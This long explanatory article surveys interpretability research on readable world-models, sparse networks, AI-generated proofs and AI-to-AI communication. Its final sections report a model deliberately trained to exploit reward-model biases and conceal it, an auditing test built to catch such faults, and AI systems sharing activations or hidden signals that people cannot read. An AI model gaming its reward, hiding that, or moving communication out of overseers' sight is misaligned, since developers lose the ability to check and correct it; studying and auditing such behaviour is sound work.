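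Existing systems write small world-models in code. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* describes TheoryCoder, in which a language model observes a simple grid game and writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do. TheoryCoder's designers gave it general concepts to start with, such as "move to". It performs well on a variety of these games, but this is far from finding new concepts in data about the whole world.

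#### Labour and computing power

Another commenter argued that computing power grows exponentially while the supply of researchers hardly grows, so whoever scales up unreadable systems will win. Ruthenis replied that computers would do everything except the final reading, and that people could go directly to the parts of the world-model they needed, with help from language models.

The commenter accepted that readability might require only a fixed amount of extra computing, but doubted that people could develop the automatic method before AI systems could do nearly all AI research themselves. Ruthenis's reply addresses the work of reading a world-model much better than the work of inventing a way to produce one.

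#### Complexity

One commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that a more powerful predictor has to be more complex. Ruthenis pointed out that a complex thing can still be easy to navigate. For example, people can look up a Wikipedia article and follow its links without keeping all of Wikipedia in mind. This is a good answer to the theorem, although Wikipedia is easy to navigate because its editors write for readers.

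#### A cost of four generations

The commenter who doubted that people can read their own world-models also questioned whether a readable world-model would be powerful enough. The commenter guessed that if people extracted one from GPT-10 and understood it as well as they understand their own, it would be only about as useful as GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time. The commenter called this a wild guess with huge uncertainty, and nobody has measured anything like it.

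The guess matters because Ruthenis wants the world-model to provide enough knowledge to get humanity out of danger from AI. Even with a four-generation loss, the world-model might contain a great deal of new biology or mathematics. But people with the readable version would be far behind other developers if those developers had GPT-10 itself.

### The agenda in 2026

Ruthenis published the agenda's four follow-up posts over four days in September 2025, and the fourth was still the newest post on Ruthenis's profile in March 2026. A later progress update lists five steps: define a well-structured world-model mathematically, specify an algorithm that finds one, make sure the algorithm is safe, make it fast enough to run, and write the code. Ruthenis thinks the definition is probably the hardest step and largely expects to finish it within 2027. Ruthenis estimates a 50% chance of having all the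 necessary theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028.

Ruthenis expects AI systems to speed up much of the work once the definition is precise. According to the update, however, making the algorithm fast enough could require an insight as important as deep learning, and that requirement might doom the project. There is no working program to test yet.

### Networks with few connections

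Two other approaches have produced results, though neither writes the world-model entirely in code. One is to train a neural network with so few connections that people can trace them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

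The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about one-sixteenth the size of the corresponding circuit in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another indicates whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

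Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. Among ten tokens, a nested list (a list inside another list) has two opening brackets and averages 0.2, while a simple list has one and averages 0.1. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the network should close it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that it did. They could also make the network close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before it. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

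These researchers understood the circuit well enough to predict mistakes that nobody had seen. However, they spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they chose ones that looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

#### How much of a sparse network people can explain

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits chosen for a task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places. To pass, a function had to cover no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only in the places the function described had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring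 it only everywhere else had to undo at most 25%.

| Network | Weights explained on the original text | Weights reliably explained on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse networks did much better, particularly on new text, but most of their remaining weights had no reliable short description. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so a reader who had all of them would still not know how the network works.

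*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Its small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers, but only eight per layer can be active at a time. An AI system described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to judge which new passages would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. In a story where Jack was hungry and went looking for something to do next, 11 neurons were enough for the model to predict "eat" almost as confidently as usual. One of these neurons represented hunger, and strongly reversing its activity made words such as "spin" more likely.

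#### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues report that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of similar ability. They could not keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in November 2026. If each GPT generation used about 100 times as much computing power as the last, as was roughly true up to GPT-4, a 100- to 1,000-fold increase equals one to one and a half generations. That is less than the commenter's guess of four, but the figure comes from tiny networks, and nobody knows how much extra computing power a large one would need.

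Larger sparse networks offered a better balance between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They suggest using sparse networks to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with simple translations between their activations. When they edited the sparse network's activations for the type of quotation mark and translated the edit to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparsity would not help enough.

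### World-models in physical quantities

Researchers already know many of the quantities that matter for a robot or a car, so they can ask for something more specific than readability. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose organising a network's internal state around quantities such as position and speed, and training the network partly on the known values of those quantities. They report that each of their four principles helped on two test problems.

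According to the definition used by Peper and colleagues, a world-model is physically interpretable if a translation v turns its internal state z into the smallest set of physical quantities that fully describes the system, and

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Here dyn is the model's prediction of its next state, and dyn_phys is what happens in the physical system. Suppose a ball is at 3 metres and moves at 2 metres per second, and the model stores ten times each value, (30, 20). The model predicts that the state one second later will be (50, 20), which translates to 5 metres and 2 metres per second. Translating (30, 20) first and then applying the laws of motion gives the same answer.

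Unlike an ordinary probe, this test covers how the state changes as well as what it contains. But it sets no limit on how complicated the translation can be, so a model could pass and still be very hard to read. The test also requires people to know the right physical quantities in advance, so it is more useful for checking a model of a familiar system than for learning new physics from one.

Models trained only to predict can pick up physical quantities without such guidance. Probes recovered several from the internal states of *LeWorldModel* (2026), which learns from video images. Its predictions did lose some finer details, such as the angle of a robot's tool. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, found that training a model to predict further ahead made position and velocity easier to read from its states. Linear probes had trouble reading drag, however,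 even though the model's forecasts of gliding objects depended on it. Someone who relied on those probes could wrongly conclude that the model ignored drag.

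## Science built by many and concepts learned by one mind

Modern science is a very large world-model that people have written in a form others can read, and it predicts eclipses and chemical reactions far better than anyone's intuition does. Ruthenis counts it as evidence that powerful knowledge can be readable. The commenter who doubted that people can read their own world-models thought this was the wrong comparison, because many people built science together, while a neural network forms its concepts alone.

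### The argument from collective science

The commenter made the point in two sentences. In full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Modern science is a joint effort.
2. A group can build only on steps that one member can convey to another.
3. Science therefore consists mostly of steps that people can understand, because the others were lost along the way.
4. Concepts that form inside a single mind never have to pass from one person to another, and they are often very hard to read. The commenter's example is research taste.
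5. The readability of science is therefore poor evidence that people could read the concepts of a network that learned by itself.

Ruthenis considers where the knowledge is now, not how people arrived at it. Many people took several decades to work out the periodic table, but a chemist who has learned it has it in their own world-model and can retrieve it, explain it and reason with it alone. No individual knows more than a small part of science, but each part has somebody who understands it.

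Both of them can be right, because the commenter's point is about what to expect from a mind that never had to explain its concepts to others. Science built by many people includes only the concepts they could explain to one another, so it doesn't show how many other concepts such a mind might learn.

The selection doesn't have to be strict to have a large effect. Suppose a student picks up an easy idea from a teacher 95% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time. After ten generations of teachers and students, the chances that each idea survives are

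0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 and 0.60¹⁰ = 0.006

so the easy idea is about a hundred times as likely to survive. Real ideas have many teachers and written copies, which improves the odds for both.

However, selection can only keep descriptions that exist. If heredity could not be described in steps a student could follow, biologists could not have found such a description, however much they needed one. The success of science is therefore evidence that readable descriptions exist for a wide range of subjects. It doesn't show that a network will use them if other descriptions predict just as well. This limitation matters more for people trying to read trained networks than for Ruthenis, whose agenda is to search for a readable description directly.

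### Research taste

Research taste is a sense of which problems are worth working on and which approaches will produce results, before there is evidence that would persuade others. Two mathematicians may know the same theorems, but one drops a hopeless approach after a week while the other spends a year on it.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described such a judgement in 1908. He was stuck on a problem about a class of functions when he went on an excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He could check this when he got home, but nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, likewise writes in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that people can sense something without knowing where the feeling comes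 from. He put a lot of effort into noticing such intuitions, and found that words and logic could interfere with them.

People seem to pass on some of their taste without stating it. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied the 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prizewinning research in the United States by 1972. Of these, 48 had worked under an older laureate. They tended to say they had learned standards and a feel for good problems from these mentors, more than facts or techniques. Selection must explain some of this pattern, because laureates can choose the most promising students. Park makes a similar claim about mathematics, which he calls a practised form of judgement that people acquire over years under supervision. He adds that nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching recordings, even of every operation ever performed.

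Taste fits the commenter's argument fairly well. A mentor can pass it on only slowly and to a few people, and it doesn't accumulate as results do. Good graduate students today know a lot of mathematics that Poincaré didn't, but few would claim to have better taste.

### What people manage to pass on

The commenter's argument depends most on the claim that a group can build only on steps its members can convey. There is good evidence that passing knowledge between people makes it more readable, but also that groups often build on things hardly anyone understands.

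#### A language that became easier to learn

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith studied this process with an invented language. It had a word for each of 27 pictures, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours making one of three movements. The first set of words was random. A participant learned the words for about half of the pictures and then named all 27, without realising that some were new. The next participant learned from those answers, and so on for ten participants. The researchers ran four such chains in each of two experiments.

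In the first experiment, later participants made far fewer mistakes, but mainly because the language had lost most of its words. In one chain, only five words remained. Everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge", whatever its shape or colour.

In the second experiment, the researchers prevented this by keeping only one picture in the next participant's lessons when a participant had used the same word for several. In one chain, the words then developed parts with their own meanings. Most words for black objects began with "n" and most words for blue ones with "l", while the ending "-plo" meant that the object bounced. A participant who had learned this pattern could name a picture they had never seen, so the pattern survived when the lessons left that picture out.

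The language became more regular without anyone trying to improve it, because each learner saw only part of it and had to guess the rest. This supports the commenter, but the evidence is limited. The experiment had only eight chains, and all the participants already spoke a language that builds words and phrases out of meaningful parts, so they may have expected this one to do the same.

The first experiment also suggests a less flattering explanation of why science is readable. A group can make its knowledge easier to learn by dropping distinctions that are hard to pass on. If scientists have done this, keeping those distinctions might make a network predict better than science does but also make it harder to read.

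#### How mathematicians explain proofs

Thurston reports that mathematicians working on the same topic can often explain the solution of an important problem to each other in minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present as a talk and fills 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which specialists need hours or days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and ask about whatever they didn't follow. With a paper, the writer has to turn ideas into symbols, and the reader has to turn the symbols back into ideas.

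This speed depends on what the listener already knows. In the years before 1980, Thurston proved that a large class of three-dimensional spaces can be cut into pieces with standard geometries. At a workshop that year, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis would have needed an hour to begin to follow them. For other parts the reverse was true, and nobody present could have grasped some parts within an hour. He had spent years developing his own ways of thinking about these spaces, and "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". Groups who studied his lecture notes told him they had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section.

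At first, the steps were locally simple only for Thurston, who had taken many of the earlier ones alone. Other mathematicians eventually caught up, mainly because he chose to explain the background instead of publishing more theorems.

He made that choice after an earlier experience with foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. As a young man he had quickly proved several major theorems about them, in papers that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, most other mathematicians had left the subject. By 1994 he thought that few people understood nearly as much about it as specialists had back then. He blamed the difficulty of the papers, but also that other people saw little credit left to win. The case supports the commenter, since much of what people failed to convey dropped out of use.

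Thurston had a stake in the dispute, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised his work on three-dimensional spaces as an important insight without a complete published proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget that he was answering them. Jaffe and Quinn wrote in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but they still thought the goal should be proof in the written record.

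#### Building on results that one can't check

Thurston's own story also counts against the commenter. Other mathematicians began using his theorem long before most of them had worked through the proof. They relied on the available documents, their experience of him and the opinions of experts he had talked to. He notes that people sometimes want to quote a result rather than learn it.

In other sciences, it is normal that nobody understands the whole of a result, though someone must understand each part. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a particle physics paper with 99 authors. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how the others had arrived at particular numbers. Hardwig concludes that people can have good reasons to believe a result even if they don't have the evidence for it and couldn't evaluate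 that evidence if they did.

Sometimes a group passes on a technique that nobody fully understands. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser. Collins later explained that this was partly because a certain wire had to be short, and early builders didn't know that its length mattered. People who copied a working laser closely made the wire short too, so they acquired the knowledge without noticing it.

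Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants, arranged in 14 chains of five people, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts and could see their predecessor's last two arrangements and how fast those wheels had gone.

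The average speed rose from roughly 125 to 145 metres an hour, close to the maximum of 154. But when the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would go faster, people at the end of a chain did no better than those at the beginning. In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for their successor. These theories were usually wrong or mentioned only one of the two factors that matter, which are how far the weights are from the centre and how they are balanced at the start. The theories didn't improve understanding overall and led people to try a narrower range of arrangements.

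A wheel is easy to improve by trial and error because each attempt gives an immediate result. Few scientific theories are like this. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) argue that people's practical reasoning about objects also helps a technology improve, even if they can't state its principles.

So the commenter's claim about conveying steps is too strong. A group can build on anything its members can copy or have good reason to trust. Theories probably do have to be readable to many people, because students need to apply them to new cases, but techniques and individual results don't. The science people have built is therefore somewhat less readable than either the commenter or Ruthenis assumes.

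### AI mathematics in autumn 2026

Recent mathematics provides a test case for steps that don't come from a human community. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved many problems that had been open for decades. The systems didn't need to make their ideas clear to any mathematician while they were looking for a proof. If concepts formed this way were usually unreadable, people should have had great trouble understanding the results.

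#### Proofs that people understood quickly

Specialists had surprisingly little trouble with some of the proofs. One concerned minimum spanning trees, where the task is to find the cheapest set of roads that connects every town, given a list of possible roads and their costs. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of roads. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one on 23 November, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credit the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model. Their own work was to verify the method carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

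*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) describes a similar division of work on another network problem. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an algorithm, and the researchers then found a simpler way to divide up the network and replaced one part of the procedure with a different technique. These changes are better evidence of understanding than a claim to have followed the proof, because it is hard to simplify an argument without knowing which parts of it matter.

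Another case is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It is about formulas that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and give a number between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if the result varies noticeably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, however many inputs there are. The proof shows that this influence is at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the formula's degree, the largest number of inputs that it multiplies together.

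The conjecture matters because a formula of degree at most 2T can describe the behaviour of a quantum computer that reads its data T times. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can look up the most influential input, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the result hardly depends on the rest. For yes-or-no questions about random data, it can therefore usually predict the quantum computer's answer without reading vastly more data than the quantum computer does.

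In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for which it had used an internal Claude model. When Aaronson (2026) wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* on 8 November, experts had already gone through the proof, and four of them had written an exposition for others. This took them weeks at most, since Aaronson had heard about the proof only several weeks earlier. He had not yet understood it himself, but he believed it because a computer had checked it and those experts had understood it, much as topologists had once relied on Thurston.

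An AI proof can even be easier to summarise than the human work that came before it. Suppose someone wants to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are not enough, using an arrangement of 1,581 points that others later reduced to 509. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that five are not enough either. Five days later, Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, summarised it in two steps:

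- If any colouring with five colours works, then so does one that is well behaved in a certain technical sense.
- No such well-behaved colouring with five colours exists.

Gasarch had expected another clever search for a large arrangement of points. The summary shows a specialist what to look for, though it doesn't explain why either step is true.

#### A proof that people found hard to read

The colouring proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on the same day. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of them. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, no fast algorithm can find even approximate solutions. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards proving this conjecture for much of her career, called a central part of the proof "some alien craziness" when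 she first read it.

Moshkovitz complained about both the paper's writing and its idea. The paper cited irrelevant work, used earlier results without explaining why they applied, and scattered related claims over many pages, so she couldn't read it without help from an AI system. The proof itself relies on a strange new code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, which is constructed recursively. She still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code.

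Better writing would fix the first complaint. The second could mean that the model used a concept that people lack. But Moshkovitz was describing her first evening with the paper, and topologists had also found Thurston's ideas foreign. She expected that people would have a lot to learn from the paper.

Nobody has measured how long people take to understand AI proofs in general. Specialists chose to write about the cases above, which probably makes them easier than average. There are also far more AI proofs than people have had time to study. When a proof interests enough specialists, they seem so far to have typically understood it within days or weeks, much faster than mathematicians absorbed some of Thurston's work.

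These results count against any claim that concepts formed outside a human community must be unreadable. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof must consist of steps that someone can check, however the system found it, and because the models learned from human papers. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with a less obvious object from another field. The model had applied a concept that people already shared to problems where they had not thought to use it.

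#### The judgement behind a proof

Sauer already knew his trick but didn't know it would work on those two problems, and the proofs don't explain what led the model to try it. Similarly, Moshkovitz spent about two years on the minimum spanning tree problem without finding a linear-time method, but once a model had found one, three other people could verify and simplify it. People can learn from a proof why a theorem is true without learning how to find the next one.

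OpenAI published very little about how its model found the proofs. Gavin Leech, Lucca Fraser and Peli Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the 372 results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Even a complete record might not help much, because it would show which approaches the model tried and in what order, but not why it thought of those approaches rather than others.

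The model may not have had especially good taste. It attempted about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or roughly 9%. A system that can try many approaches quickly can succeed with worse taste than a person who can try only a few each year. But Leech and colleagues report that each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing on average. That seems too little for blind search, since there are far too many possible arguments to try at random.

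Human papers leave out this judgement as well. Thurston says that mathematicians mostly wanted his way of thinking, not his proof, and that the written record differs a lot from how people think. But a student could pick up some of his judgement by working beside him for years. Nobody yet knows whether people can similarly acquire a model's judgement by studying many of its proofs. The grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's solutions, which suggests that it might be possible.

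Until then, anyone with access to a model can use its taste by giving it another problem, but learning from that taste is hard. This is a good example of what the commenter had in mind, since people can read the steps the model produces but not the judgement that chose them.

#### Proofs that only a computer has checked

A computer can also confirm a proof that people haven't read. Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software checks every step of a formal proof against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Lean is the most widely used program for this. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Three of OpenAI's papers without one have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

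This gives people a new reason to trust a result they don't understand. Hardwig's physicists relied on colleagues who understood the parts they didn't, but everyone can have excellent reason to believe a formal proof that nobody understands.

People still have to understand what the theorem states. In late October, OpenAI announced a formal proof that one version of Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five experts reviewed the material, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They write that the hard question was whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced, rather than whether the proof was valid, "which a computer settles". The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish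 that the theory was Yang-Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

Other formal proofs have had worse problems of this kind. Park describes an attempt to formalise an AI system's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points that are one unit apart. Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, so the automated system filled the gap with placeholders, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. The error was in the meaning of the definitions rather than the logic, so someone had to notice it.

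The committee took about a month to check the statement of the Yang-Mills theorem, and understanding the proof will take longer. Julien Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the material apart from the Lean version runs to 1,147 pages. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held and said it would organise meetings to help people understand the work.

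Other researchers can use a theorem in the meantime. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cites the minimum spanning tree result and appeared in the same month. Mathematicians have always quoted some results on trust, but they could usually find a person who understood the proof. Aaronson thinks people would find new uses for the ideas in all 372 papers if they understood them, and gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

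### Whether teams of AI systems need readable steps

Many AI systems now work in teams, so the pressure that made human science readable might apply to them too. The commenter accepted this possibility. If AI systems can also build up knowledge only through steps they can convey, those steps will at least be readable to other AI systems.

Most AI systems that work in teams currently communicate in text. A system that has worked out part of a problem must put its result into words that another system can use, as a scientist does. People can usually read those words. But AI systems can also share knowledge in ways that people can't.

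#### Sharing weights

Two copies of a network can combine what they have learned without describing it. Suppose a certain weight starts at 0.50 in both copies. Training on chemistry raises it to 0.54 in one copy, and training on law raises it to 0.52 in the other. If engineers set this weight in both copies to the average, 0.53, and do the same for every other weight, each copy gains something from the subject it was not trained on. This works best when training has not moved the two sets of weights far apart.

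The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton often cites this as a major advantage of digital minds. People can't do it, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to rebuild it from those words.

Weight sharing is already routine when companies train a large model on thousands of chips. Typically, each group of chips holds an identical copy of the network and processes different text, and all the groups apply the same averaged adjustment. One could call these copies a group of learners, but nothing in the process favours knowledge that is easy to explain. How the members of a group communicate therefore matters more than the commenter's contrast between groups and single minds.

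#### Exchanging activations

AI systems can also send each other activations instead of words. If a model's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, then each token it sends carries at most 17 bits of information, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. An activation made up of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

which is nearly 4,000 times as much. The receiving model may not be able to use most of this, but the activation can still contain details that the sender would have lost by choosing a single word.

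Several studies from 2025 report that this works. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through its calculation and combined its activation with one from another model. The models did better on a range of tasks than when they exchanged text, and used less computing power. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's stored internal results into a form another model could use. This was also faster and more accurate than exchanging text. The method can therefore work between different models, although they need a translator.

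These were mostly short question-and-answer tasks, and it is unclear how much AI teams would gain on long research projects. But if the advantage holds up, developers will have a reason to stop using text. People supervising such a team would then need tools like those for reading activations to interpret the messages. Pierucci and colleagues warn that concepts unfamiliar to people could spread among AI systems this way, with readable messages showing only part of the process. They present this as a possibility to investigate, not as an observed result.

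Even text can carry information that people can't read. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the original model on these lists, it began to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models didn't start from the same base model. Near-identical models can apparently pick up patterns in each other's output that people and unrelated models can't.

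#### What could keep the steps readable

AI systems still face some pressure to express their work in shared, explicit forms. Teams that include models from several companies need a common format, and text is the easiest one. AI systems also have to write code, use software made for people and report to their users. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only explicit steps, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

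The experiment with the invented language suggests another way to preserve some of the pressure. The language became regular because every learner was new to it and saw only part of it. Two copies of a model that share all their weights have no such gap in knowledge between them, but developers could create one by making AI systems pass on their work through short texts to a model that has never seen it, preferably one of a different design.

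There is some evidence that this helps with simple networks. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), Fushan Li and Michael Bowling had one network learn to describe objects to another in made-up symbols. When they regularly replaced the listener with an untrained one, the speaker developed a more regular language, which new listeners could learn faster.

People can't necessarily read a language just because it is regular. Someone who came across "-plo" in the invented language would still have to learn that it meant bouncing. But its meaning stayed much the same from word to word, so they could have worked it out from a few examples, which no one could do with a random list of words.

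## Explanations for people and explanations for other AI systems

AI systems may learn to read each other's concepts long before people can. Whether that would be enough depends on what people want an explanation for. Researchers who set out to make a model interpretable can have any of three aims, and each calls for its own test:

- A person understands the model. They should then be better at predicting what it will do in new cases, or at catching its mistakes.
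- An AI system understands the model and acts on what it finds, perhaps by stopping the model or reporting to its developers. The test is whether these decisions and reports are right in cases where someone already knows the answer.
- An AI system understands the model and teaches a person. That person should still be able to predict the model's behaviour with the teacher switched off.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a million lines of notes might make an AI monitor very accurate but be useless to a person.

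In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a system for experts such as doctors. An AI agent would examine a medical model's internals and explain the model's diagnosis in terms a doctor can evaluate. Barez would judge the explanation by whether it helps the doctor catch errors, so an explanation that makes a wrong answer more convincing would count as a failure. If the doctor objects, the agent would permanently change the model.

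One of Barez's examples shows how much this depends on the expert. A patient who has just taken a long flight has a cough and is short of breath. The model suggests a lung infection, and the explanation shows that it didn't account for the flight or the possibility of jet lag, which Barez treats as the more likely diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't make people breathless, and breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. The explanation correctly draws attention to the flight, but a doctor who concluded from it that the patient had jet lag would make the model permanently worse.

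### What each reader can handle

People and AI systems differ most in how much they can read. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, writes about 500 tokens on each activation. Describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation therefore produces 5 million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read them, but many copies of an AI system could divide up the text and read it quickly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to produce the descriptions for transcripts much longer than this.

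An AI reader also needs less translation. It can work with a machine-only synonym such as "lack", thousands of short Python functions, or the activations themselves, while a person needs an explanation that comes down to distinctions they can already make. However, language models learned most of their vocabulary from people, so one model may have no word for another's unfamiliar concept either.

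An AI system can check an explanation by running thousands of experiments, while a person usually has to rely on a sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI grader to pick out descriptions suggesting that a model thought it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader reads descriptions as a person would, but not that the descriptions are true. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions are right around 64% of the time about general topics, but only 24% of the time about specific quotes or numbers.

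### AI systems that investigate other AI systems

In automated interpretability, an AI system does the interpreting. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an early large example, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 looked at passages that activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only the description to guess how active the neuron would be on other passages. The researchers scored each description by how closely these guesses matched the neuron's actual activity.

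Nobody had to read the descriptions, so the researchers could cover all 307,200 neurons in the model. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the AI company Goodfire, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

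Newer systems choose their own experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately given a hidden fault. The researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, the study found that all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

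The investigator was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the faulty model and use various tools. It succeeded if its report went beyond noting the chocolate in the recipes and established that the faulty model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they could use an autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they could not, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the faulty model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found one that described this as a known reward-model bias.

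Knowing the cause of a model's habits is more useful than having a longer list of them, because it lets an investigator predict new ones. The researchers who built the faulty model trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, and it exploited the other five as well. An investigator who had found the Oxford study could have predicted this.

A success rate of 12% may sound too low to be useful, but developers can repeat the investigation. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

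1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72%

compared with 26% at a success rate of 3%. The developers would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need a way to recognise the right one. In this case they could test each proposed cause by using it to predict further habits.

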